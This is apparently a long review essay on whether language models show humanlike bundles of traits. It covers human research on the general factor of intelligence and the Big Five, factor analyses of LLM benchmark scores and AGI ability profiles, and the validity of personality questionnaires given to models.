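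Measurement errors can create false evidence for each of the three outcomes. Unreliable tests weaken correlations, which makes a cluster seem to have fallen apart. Response bias can produce high scores on traits that are unrelated in people, which looks like a new cluster. A model may also have learned enough about personality tests from its training data to reproduce the human pattern in its answers while behaving quite differently, so self-reports alone are weak evidence that it has copied the human cluster.

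Each prediction may hold for only part of the bundle. Belief and desire may go together by definition, temperament and self-description may come from human text, and politeness and caution may be linked only because developers reward both. To tell whether a model has copied the human cluster or formed a different one, we also need to know how strongly the traits are connected in people. If reasoning ability and sociability are almost unrelated in people, a model in which they are unrelated has reproduced the human pattern.

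## How tightly are these traits bundled in humans?

Nearly every adult can reason and has some characteristic degree of sociability, but how well people reason is almost unrelated to how sociable they are. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, put the correlation between sociability and general mental ability at 0.10, using samples totaling 420,900 people.

Similarly, almost every adult has all four traits in the wider bundle, but how strongly two traits correlate depends heavily on which two are compared. Correlations between different kinds of mental ability are by far the strongest.

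### Mental tests

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* tested 217 adults in Ecuador on 11 tests and found that all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. Bryan and Mayer (2020) pooled 60 articles on broad mental abilities and found an average correlation of 0.52 to 0.66 between them, depending on the statistical model. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.6 means that someone who is above average in one ability has about a 70% chance of being above average in another.

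With correlations like these, factor analysis usually produces a general factor. Utah Valley University reports that its researchers Warne and Burningham examined data sets from 31 countries and found that 96.9% of the data sets were consistent with one. On average, the factor accounted for about 46% of the variance in test scores, so more than half came from something else, such as narrower abilities or luck on the day of the test.

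### Ability and personality

Stanek and Ones published their main results in the journal PNAS. According to the University of Minnesota's *Research Brief*, they drew on more than 1,300 studies with over two million participants from 50 countries. These are their figures for general mental ability and the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality:

| Trait | Observed correlation with ability | Corrected correlation | People |
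|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.21 | 0.26 | 280,446 |
| Neuroticism | -0.07 | -0.08 | 403,087 |
| Extraversion | -0.01 | -0.02 | 393,929 |
| Agreeableness | -0.01 | -0.01 | 329,621 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.01 | 0.01 | 345,165 |

The corrected figures estimate what the correlations would be if the tests were perfectly reliable. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. For example, if both reliabilities are 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.21 becomes 0.21 / 0.8 = 0.26.

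Even the correlation between ability and openness is modest. Someone of above-average ability has about a 58% chance of being above average in openness, and about a 47% chance of being above average in neuroticism. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* lists older meta-analyses with similar correlations, from 0.25 to 0.33 for openness and from -0.10 to -0.15 for neuroticism. The correlations also vary between studies, and Stanek and Ones estimate that the middle 80% of true values run from 0.11 to 0.42 for openness and from -0.20 to 0.04 for neuroticism, so neuroticism may have no link with ability in some groups.

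Some narrower traits correlate more strongly with ability than the broad dimensions they belong to. Conscientiousness includes industriousness, which correlates 0.32 with ability, and orderliness, which correlates -0.06. Within agreeableness, compassion correlates 0.26 and politeness zero. *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones's book on the same research, adopts a guideline that counts 0.1 as a small effect, 0.2 as medium and 0.3 as large. By that guideline, industriousness has a large correlation with ability, although conscientiousness as a whole has none. Some of these figures depend heavily on a few huge samples. The one for compassion comes from only 17 samples with a total of 357,568 people. *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) repeated the analysis without the largest sample. Most results barely changed, and the rest tended to get weaker.

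Openness also combines facets that differ in how closely they are linked to ability. The link is strongest for interest in ideas (0.40) and very weak for fantasy (0.08) and a taste for art and beauty (0.06). When people report how much they enjoy difficult ideas, their answers partly reflect how good they are at them. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, argue that personality and ability are hard to separate in general, because personality affects how people perform on tests and ability affects how they answer questionnaires. For instance, an anxious person may score below their real ability, and test anxiety correlates -0.20 with measured ability.

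Desire is harder to measure on a single scale, because people differ in what they want as well as how much they want it. The closest measures in Stanek and Ones's data are ambition, which correlates 0.06 with ability, and striving for achievement, which correlates 0.04. Both measure how hard people strive, so they don't show whether better reasoners have more consistent preferences.

Evidence about the self-model is even thinner. Bryan and Mayer (2021) analysed 87 studies and found that abilities for understanding people form a group distinct from abilities for reasoning about things. The group includes personal intelligence, the ability to reason about personality, including one's own. But distinct abilities can still correlate, and someone could judge other people very well while being quite wrong about themselves.

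### One common cause, or abilities that help each other?

Charles Spearman, who invented factor analysis at the start of the twentieth century, thought that a kind of mental energy affected performance on all the tests. Later psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size instead. In each of these theories, test scores correlate because a single quantity affects them all. None is generally accepted.

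*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes an alternative called mutualism, and compares the mind to a lake. Suppose that lakes with clear water also tend to have more fish and more kinds of plants. An ecologist could explain this by how the plants, fish and water affect one another, without a single "lake factor". Similarly, a child with better short-term memory can develop better problem-solving strategies, which in turn make more efficient use of memory. Boyd's theory of natural kinds allows for both a single underlying cause and traits that affect one another.

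In words, the mutualism equation is:

growth of an ability = its own growth, which slows near a limit + help from the other abilities

In symbols:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The growth rate parameter aᵢ scales that speed, and Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach without help from the others. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all abilities except i. The values of aᵢ and Kᵢ differ from person to person, but Mᵢⱼ is the same for everyone.

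Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew each ability's limit independently, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. They set every link between abilities to just 0.05. Once the abilities had stopped growing, the correlations between them were close to 0.5, a single factor fitted the data well, and every ability loaded strongly on it.

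A little algebra explains why. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus 0.05 times the total of the other fifteen abilities. Solving these sixteen equations together gives:

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × sum of all sixteen limits) / 1.05

Each ability depends partly on its own limit and partly on a sum that is the same for all sixteen. People whose limits add up to a high total are therefore somewhat better at everything. In units of one limit's variance, and leaving out the 1.05, which cancels, each ability has a variance of 2.04 and each pair of abilities has a covariance of 1.04. The correlation between any two abilities is therefore 1.04 / 2.04, or about 0.51.

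The sum combines sixteen unrelated quantities, so it is not a common cause in the way that room temperature is. One person may have a high total because their limits for memory are exceptionally high, another because their limits for language are, and a third because none of their limits is especially low.

Van der Maas and colleagues also simulated a common cause by removing the links and drawing limits that correlated at 0.5, and the results looked almost the same. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) points out that mutualism with equal links and a single factor with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations, so researchers could not use test scores to tell these two models apart, however many people took the tests.

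Testing whether abilities change together could help distinguish a common cause from mutualism, the idea that abilities strengthen one another. If a common cause explains the correlations, training a child's vocabulary should not improve the child's arithmetic, whereas mutualism predicts at least a small improvement. In practice, training one ability tends to help others only weakly, and mostly closely related ones. Mutualism requires only weak links between abilities, so these findings are not strong evidence for a common cause.

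Evidence from childhood is also disputed. In a 1949 study, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years and at age 18. Mutualism predicts this, because in the model the early levels of the abilities don't affect their final levels. Gilles Gignac objects that the general factor is already stable from the age of three, when the abilities have had little time to help one another. Van der Maas and Kan reply that his main premise is wrong.

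A third explanation is that any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues think all three may be partly right.

Mutualism could also connect the rest of the bundle. Success can increase motivation, which leads to more success, and controlling one's emotions helps at school. But in the simulation, links of only 0.05 were enough to produce correlations of about 0.5. The near-zero correlations between ability and most of the Big Five therefore suggest that any such links between them are very weak or that something cancels them out.

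### What brain damage can separate

Brain damage offers a more direct test of whether people can lose one trait and keep the others. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. Afterwards, Molaison could not form lasting memories of events. Yet Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that Molaison's IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and that they had found no deficit in his reasoning. A person can evidently keep the kind of reasoning that IQ tests measure without forming new memories of events.

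Molaison's operation removed much of his hippocampus, which is part of one of the two brain mechanisms that Buckner suggested might hold flexible cognition together. His case counts against that suggestion, unless the hippocampus matters mainly while the other abilities are developing.

The case is also awkward for mutualism. With the simulation's settings, a typical ability reaches a level of 12. If an injury destroyed one of the sixteen abilities, the equation implies that the other fifteen would fall to about 10 because each would lose some of its support, but Molaison's IQ did not fall. A defender of mutualism could answer that abilities help one another develop but no longer depend on that help once they have matured. The equation would have to be changed to allow for this.

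A person's self-model can keep knowledge of their character after losing memory of their past. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, Kent Cochrane, known as K.C., could not recall any event from his life, though his intelligence remained in the normal range. The accident also made him quieter and less outgoing. When the psychologist Endel Tulving had him rate his own personality, his ratings agreed well with his mother's description of him after the accident, not before it. He had learned what he was now like without remembering any occasion on which he had behaved that way. A test of what someone knows about their own character is therefore a poor substitute for a test of what they know about their own past, and vice versa.

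The case closest to a split between reasoning and desire is a patient known as E.V.R., whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Surgeons had removed parts of his frontal lobes along with a tumour. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests and could reason sensibly about the social and moral problems researchers gave him. In his own life, however, he lost jobs, went bankrupt and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. He still wanted things, but the damage had removed much of his ability to turn his preferences into steady choices.

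These men's injuries separated parts of the traits, or damaged one trait far more than another, but none of the men completely lost reasoning, personality, desire or self-knowledge. All three had developed normally for decades before their injuries, so their cases can't show whether someone could learn to reason without ever wanting anything.

### Differences between people and changes within one

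A correlation across people need not hold within any one person, and can even reverse. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice. But a typist who speeds up will probably make more mistakes.

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that psychologists often overlook this difference when they interpret factors. They imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. Perception and memory are among the steps, but general intelligence describes how Einstein differs from other people rather than a step he took to find the answer.

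Making a person taller has the same effect as replacing them with someone taller. Einstein in platform shoes, for example, can reach a high shelf just as a taller person could. Borsboom and colleagues point out that nobody has shown the same for intelligence.

They also describe simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which each person had a different factor structure. One person's scores varied over time along a single factor, another's along two, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone's scores from a single moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted extremely well, even though it was wrong for most people. In 1998, Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf found a similar mismatch in real personality data. When they measured the same people repeatedly, the structure of a person's changes over time often differed substantially from the Big Five.

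The size of the gap probably depends on the trait. A person's mood may vary from day to day along the same dimension on which people differ. A perfectly stable trait wouldn't vary within a person, so it could distinguish people but not explain how any one of them changes.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if a factor causes anything, it must do so within individuals. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, says this objection makes clear the strong assumptions behind models that treat factors as causes. Under mutualism, a general factor can exist without meeting Weinberger's condition. The simulated people have a general factor as a group, but none of them has a general ability that causes their other abilities.

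The right human comparison for a language model therefore depends on the experiment. Researchers who measure how traits correlate across many models can compare their results with the correlations that Stanek and Ones collected. If they retrain a single model, the better comparison is how one person changes after learning something new or suffering an injury.

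## Do a model's reasoning abilities rise and fall together?

Language models that do well on one reasoning test usually do well on others. These correlations are often stronger than those between people's broad mental abilities, which are about 0.52 to 0.66. Despite these correlations, a model can completely lack an ability that nearly every adult has. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for forming long-term memories.

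### Factor studies of benchmark scores

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. In these studies, each model counts as one respondent and each benchmark as one test.

Ryan Burnell and colleagues ran the first such factor analysis in 2023, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). They compared 29 models, the largest with over a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They kept three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so the factors were far from independent. The three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which is unsurprising with so few models.

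A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed redundant ones and analysed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. They expected separate factors for abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, as in people, but couldn't get that structure to fit the data. They found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that they preferred the term "general achievement" to "intelligence" because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

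In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than those found in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

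Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance. This sum, called the first component, captured 90% of the total variance.

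| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Tasks from one benchmark collection | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% of variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% of variance |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. A principal component includes some of the random error and quirks of individual tests as well as what the tests have in common, which raises its percentage. Using few tests raises it too. With five tests, the first component would capture at least 20% of the variance even if none of them correlated.

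Krakauer also reports that all 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.82. One sentence in the paper gives the number of benchmarks as six, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs. The correct number is eight, which form 28 pairs. In the six-benchmark set, however, programming and a harder test of general knowledge correlated at just 0.04.

### Has the general factor weakened?

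Models' scores rose throughout the years Krakauer studied. The "fall" in his title refers to a drop in the share of variance that the first component captures when he analyses each period separately. On the five core benchmarks, that share was 92% for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for seven models released in the following six months.

If every pair of five tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 4r) / 5. A share of 92% therefore corresponds to an average correlation of 0.90, and 77% to 0.71. Even after the fall to 77%, the models' scores were more strongly correlated than people's broad abilities are.

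Pooling all the periods hides the change, because the newest models score higher than the oldest on every benchmark. Release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. When Krakauer subtracts this trend, the first component's share of the variance across all 19 models drops from 90% to 77%.

He attributes the fall to specialisation, as some developers began to build models that reason at length before answering or that rely on tools. The tests may also have become too easy, since average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models score near the maximum, the differences between them are small and depend more on luck, which weakens correlations. Seven models per period are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

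The evidence for a further fall is very weak. For models released after September 2024, the first component's share was 64%, but this figure comes from four models on four benchmarks. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on the same benchmarks, about one shuffle in twenty produced a share that high, and with four models it would happen far more often. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in a much larger sample, which also suggests that the general factor has not broken up.

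Krakauer argues that models trade some abilities off against others beneath the general component. After he removed that component, the average correlation between the remainders of the five benchmark scores was -0.24. But the correlation would be about this low even without trade-offs. The benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remainders then add up to about zero, which forces their average correlation to be around -1/4.

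The correlations differed between pairs. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, so there may be narrower abilities beneath the general one, as there are in people.

### Reasoning ability or size?

A general factor across models can appear without any one model using a single mechanism for all its reasoning. If larger models are better at both arithmetic and reading, the two scores will correlate even if every model uses separate circuits for the two tasks. Differences in training compute could have the same effect. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks, both of which could contribute to the correlation.

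Kearns tried to separate ability from size using 4,395 openly available models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The models' scores came from 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's parameter count and correlated the prediction errors between tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so parameter count explains part of the correlation between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

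An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Parameter count explained nearly half of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a stand-in for size. The thesis proposes an alternative in which size influences several abilities and the abilities produce the scores. It also allows for the fact that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as models grow, from the level of guessing up to a ceiling. To straighten the curve, Kearns rescales each score, essentially as follows:

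rescaled score = log((score − chance) / (1 − score))

Here "chance" is the score a model would get by guessing. In this analysis, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first is strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on humour and judgements about causes, and the third on tasks that require tracking changes over several steps.

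Kearns takes this as evidence that the general factor appeared only because of differences in model size. But an analysis of the rescaled scores without any information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling broke up the dominant factor. The new approach predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than a rival method did for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

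Removing the effect of size can also remove too much. Larger models might do better at everything because they have a better general mechanism for reasoning. In that case, size would cause the correlations by improving the mechanism, and subtracting the effect of size would hide most of the evidence for the mechanism.

However, two models with the same parameter count may have learned from very different amounts of text, so the remaining correlation of 0.48 could still come from differences in training. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few originals. Kearns kept every model with complete results, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,395 independent models.

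Krakauer thinks the strongest evidence that the general factor is more than a statistical by-product is that it also appears among models released within a few months of each other. This rules out improvement over time as the main explanation, but differences in size or training budget could still explain the factor, since these can be large even between models released in the same month.

### Uneven profiles

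Benchmarks mostly test what developers want models to do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead based their tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of factor analysis. They adapted the kinds of tests psychologists give people and divided them into ten domains, each worth 10 points. A model that scored 100 would match a highly proficient, well-educated adult in every domain.

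| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The later model scored seven points higher in reasoning and six points higher in mathematics, but no higher in three other domains. Two of those three are memory storage and memory retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues test storage by asking, for instance, whether a model can recall the plot of a film it saw last weekend or apply a formatting rule it learned earlier in the week. They test retrieval by checking how fluently a model draws on what it knows and how often it makes things up. Neither model earned any points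 for avoiding fabrication.

A total score can hide such gaps. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) converts the same results to a scale from 0 to 100 and compares the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score lowers it sharply. For working memory, GPT-5 gets 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for vision and 50 for combining senses. The ordinary average is 43.8, and the geometric mean is 1.9. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the 1.9 depends on the tiny number used to replace it. Replacing the zero with 1 would give about 19.

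Such uneven profiles are compatible with a strong general factor, because an ability that every model lacks doesn't vary between models and so can't correlate with anything. The factor studies also left such abilities out, since their benchmarks were mostly knowledge, reasoning and programming tasks.

The closest human parallel to GPT-5's profile is Henry Molaison, whose brain surgery left him able to reason well but unable to form lasting memories of events. This combination is normal for a language model whose weights stay fixed after training.

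### Later models and the weak domains

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the zeros for storage describe models from 2023 and 2025. Haznitrama and colleagues provide somewhat newer evidence on working memory and visual reasoning. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use with patients and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Google's later Gemini 3 Pro.

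In the test of spatial working memory, a token is in one of several boxes, and the player opens them one at a time to find it. The token then moves to a box that hasn't held it before. A good player avoids boxes that can't contain it. The score is

(tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

A player who finds all eight tokens in 40 guesses, four of them avoidable errors, would score 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. A language model has no record of earlier moves unless the text includes one, so the researchers supplied the full history at every turn. Their version therefore tests whether a model can use information rather than whether it can remember it.

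Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.00 on the easy version with pictures and averaged 0.79 on the hard one, where its results varied widely between runs. Eleven people who had to remember their own moves averaged 0.96 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one, and people who could see the history scored about 0.98 overall. In one condition, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 with pictures alone to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words. The description contained no new information about the game, so much of GPT-5's difficulty came from working with pictures. Weaker models often made more basic errors, such as choosing boxes that didn't exist.

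In the second test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, test-takers find the missing piece of a pattern. People scored about 81% on the usual version, made of shapes, and about 43% on one made of letters and symbols. The models tended to do better with symbols than with shapes, and GPT-5 scored 54% on the symbol version with multiple-choice answers. The models' scores on the shape version correlated at only 0.09 with their average on ordinary benchmarks. Even with all ten models, the plausible range for that correlation would be about -0.6 to 0.7, which is too wide to tell whether visual reasoning lies outside the general factor.

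In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player must work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. The rule then changes without warning. More models reached the human range on this test than on either of the other two. However, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for adaptation, an ability they illustrate with the same card test. The two studies presented their tasks differently, and Hendrycks and colleagues used the mode in which GPT-5 sets its own thinking time. A gap in a model's profile may therefore be partly due to how the test was given.

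Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the same conditions were hard for models and people. Two people's patterns of difficulty typically correlated at 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern correlated with the human one at 0.79, and GPT-5's at 0.72. For the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative, so they did relatively well on some conditions where people struggled and badly on some that people found easy. Even so, models' average scores across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks. The models' abilities therefore varied together, as people's do, but for most models the hard conditions were not the ones that were hard for people.

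### General intelligence as a cluster

The missing memory is a problem for the view that general intelligence is a cluster of abilities that support one another. Brett Reynolds's *From Checklists to Clusters* proposes treating general intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster in Boyd's sense. An evaluation would then have to test both the abilities and whatever keeps them together. Reynolds criticises the ten-domain score for weighting every domain equally and for testing a model only once.

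The paper addresses the first problem by giving more weight to the domains most closely tied to the general factor in people and to those on which other abilities depend. Its illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed. The full set of weights raises GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64 because storage counts for less than before. This is an odd result for a proposal that stresses how much a system lacks without lasting memory.

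The second problem calls for repeated tests. Reynolds would measure a model's profile, change the conditions and measure it again. The changes could include rewording the questions, taking away tools or waiting a week. The profile-stability index then measures how well the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives. The following scores are invented:

| Ability | Baseline | Reworded questions | No search tool or saved notes |
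|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Knowledge | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Vision | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Memory | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 60 | 55 | 45 |

The first step is to correlate each new profile with the baseline. For the reworded questions, r = 0.949, and for the test without tools, r = 0.789. Averaging correlations directly can be misleading, so Reynolds first converts them with Fisher's transformation, z = arctanh(r), which stretches the scale near its ends. This gives 1.82 and 1.07, with an average of 1.44. Converting back gives tanh(1.44) = 0.89. The last step puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

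index = (1 + 0.89) / 2 = 0.95

Reynolds suggests that a value of at least 0.85 indicates a robust profile. This model passes easily, although its memory score halved and its knowledge score fell by 30 points when it lost its tools. The index measures only a profile's shape, so Reynolds recommends reporting a second number for its level. Here the average scores are 55/60 and 45/60 of the baseline, which gives a level of 0.83.

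The index has other weaknesses. A value of 0.5 means that the new profile has no correlation with the old one, although it could be mistaken for moderate stability. And if a single retest cuts every score by exactly half, the correlation is 1 and its transformed value is infinite. That makes the average infinite and the index 1, even if other retests scrambled the profile.

Two further indices cover learning. The durable-learning index measures what proportion of newly taught facts or procedures a model retains when tested in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. The error-decay index measures whether a model makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts, with a penalty for getting worse between attempts. Reynolds takes the geometric mean of all three indices, so a model that scores 0.9 for profile stability, 0.9 for error decay and 0.2 for durable learning gets only about 0.54 overall.

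Researchers disagree about whether models should have to take these tests without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues describe using long inputs in place of memory, and search in place of reliable recall, as workarounds that create an illusion of generality. Reynolds accepts a tool as a real extension of an ability if performance declines only gradually without it. Krakauer objects that testing a model without its usual tools is like testing a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. The disagreement is partly about whether the tools count as part of the system being tested. A model may be able to reason but lack lasting memory on its own, and it has both if its saved notes are counted as part of the system.

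All the scores in Reynolds's paper are illustrative, and the paper doesn't apply the indices to any real model. One of its testable predictions is that models with poor durable learning will lose more of their ability to solve new reasoning problems after a three-day delay than models that retain what they learn. This seems likely to fail for a model with fixed weights, because nothing in the model changes during the delay. In a fresh session, it should reason as well as it did three days earlier. By Reynolds's own standard, that result would show that the theory is wrong about how reasoning depends on memory.

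Stable scores also wouldn't show that the abilities support one another, since unrelated abilities would be just as stable in an unchanging model. Reynolds suggests that later work test this more directly by deliberately weakening one ability and measuring how far the others fall.

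## Do models' questionnaire answers show the human dimensions of personality?

People who call themselves the life of the party usually also say that they talk to lots of people at parties, and rarely describe themselves as introverted. These answers reveal much less about how tidy they are. Psychologists found the Big Five by looking for groups of descriptions that tend to apply to the same people, so "extraversion" names a pattern in the answers of many people. If language models have the same dimensions of personality, their answers should fall into the same groups.

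Researchers usually test this with confirmatory factor analysis. They decide in advance which items belong to which factor, calculate the correlations that this arrangement implies, and compare them with the correlations in the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) summarises how well the two match. A CFI of 1 is a perfect match, and by convention anything below 0.95 is too low. But people's answers to personality questionnaires often give a CFI below 0.95 too, so the fairest comparison is with a human sample.

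For language models, the result depends heavily on whether the respondents are different models, repeated runs of one model, or personas played by one model.

### One model, many runs

Peereboom and colleagues gave the same two questionnaires to people and to three OpenAI models. The HEXACO-60 has ten items for each of six traits, roughly the Big Five plus honesty-humility. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items about four unpleasant traits, such as sadistic cruelty. The researchers recruited 401 people in the UK and kept the 365 who passed an attention check and did not rush. They also collected 401 responses from each model, of which 399 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 from GPT-4 and all 401 from GPT-4 Turbo were usable.

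| Respondents | HEXACO-60 | Dark Side of Humanity Scale |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mediocre fit (CFI 0.75) | Suitable for factor analysis |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Impossible result, with correlations between factors above 1 | Items share too little variation to form factors |
| GPT-4 | The calculation never reached a solution | Items share too little variation to form factors |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Some answers never varied, so no analysis was possible | Some answers never varied, so no analysis was possible |

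Because the human fit was also well below 0.95, Peereboom and colleagues ran a second analysis of the HEXACO-60 that let the data determine how the items grouped. The human answers formed seven factors instead of six, but most items still grouped with others written for the same trait. In GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait they were about. Two other GPT-4 factors each consisted of a few related items about honesty-humility or emotionality. The researchers repeated the analysis at each of ten fixed levels of output randomness and again found no sensible structure.

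Average scores would have hidden this problem. In people, honesty-humility correlated negatively with the four dark traits, as expected, with correlations between -0.33 and -0.57. GPT-4's correlations were weaker but also negative, at about -0.23, so a study that looked only at averages could have concluded that the questionnaires work for GPT-4. In GPT-3.5 Turbo the correlations were about +0.41, meaning that runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on the dark traits.

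These failures are weak evidence that the models lack humanlike traits, because a person might fail the same test. If someone filled in the same questionnaire four hundred times, their answers would vary through slips and changes of mood, while their character stayed the same. Borkenau and Ostendorf found that the structure of one person's changes over time often differs from the Big Five. Peereboom and colleagues accept that their analysis may not apply if a model is more like an individual than a population, but they argue that honesty-humility and the dark traits should still correlate in the expected direction. It isn't clear why these traits should correlate if the runs differ only through random word choice. The factor made of reverse-keyed items is more informative, since it suggests that the runs differed partly in how question wording affected the answers.

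Repeated runs of the same model may also give researchers almost no variation to analyse. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even with the randomness turned up. They then created some variation by choosing the first answer themselves and letting the model continue from there, but the resulting answers still did not form five factors.

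### One model, many personas

Asking a model to play different characters produces more variation. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 a hundred personas, each described in a few short statements, such as being a vegan with a job in marketing. Each persona answered the 60 items of the BFI-2, a standard Big Five questionnaire. These are the results when a model answered all the items in one conversation:

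| Respondents | Internal consistency (α) | Fit for one trait at a time (CFI) | Fit for all five traits (CFI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 came close to the human figure when the researchers analysed each trait separately, but not when they analysed all five together. The comparison for all five is only approximate because the human figure comes from a different questionnaire. The BFI-2's designers get a nearly acceptable fit in people by dividing each trait into three parts and adding a factor for the general tendency to agree. With this more complex structure, the calculation failed for every model. The models also had a strong tendency to agree, often accepting both an item and its opposite.

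Llama 2 had the highest internal consistency and the worst fit. Internal consistency, which researchers usually measure with Cronbach's alpha (α), depends on the number of items in a scale and their average correlation:

α = (number of items × average correlation) / (1 + (number of items − 1) × average correlation)

Suppose that every item in a questionnaire has the same variance and correlates 0.3 with every other item, whichever trait it is about. A nine-item scale then has a Cronbach's α of 2.7 / 3.4, or 0.79, which most psychologists would accept. All five scales would look reliable, even though the questionnaire contained a single factor and no separate traits.

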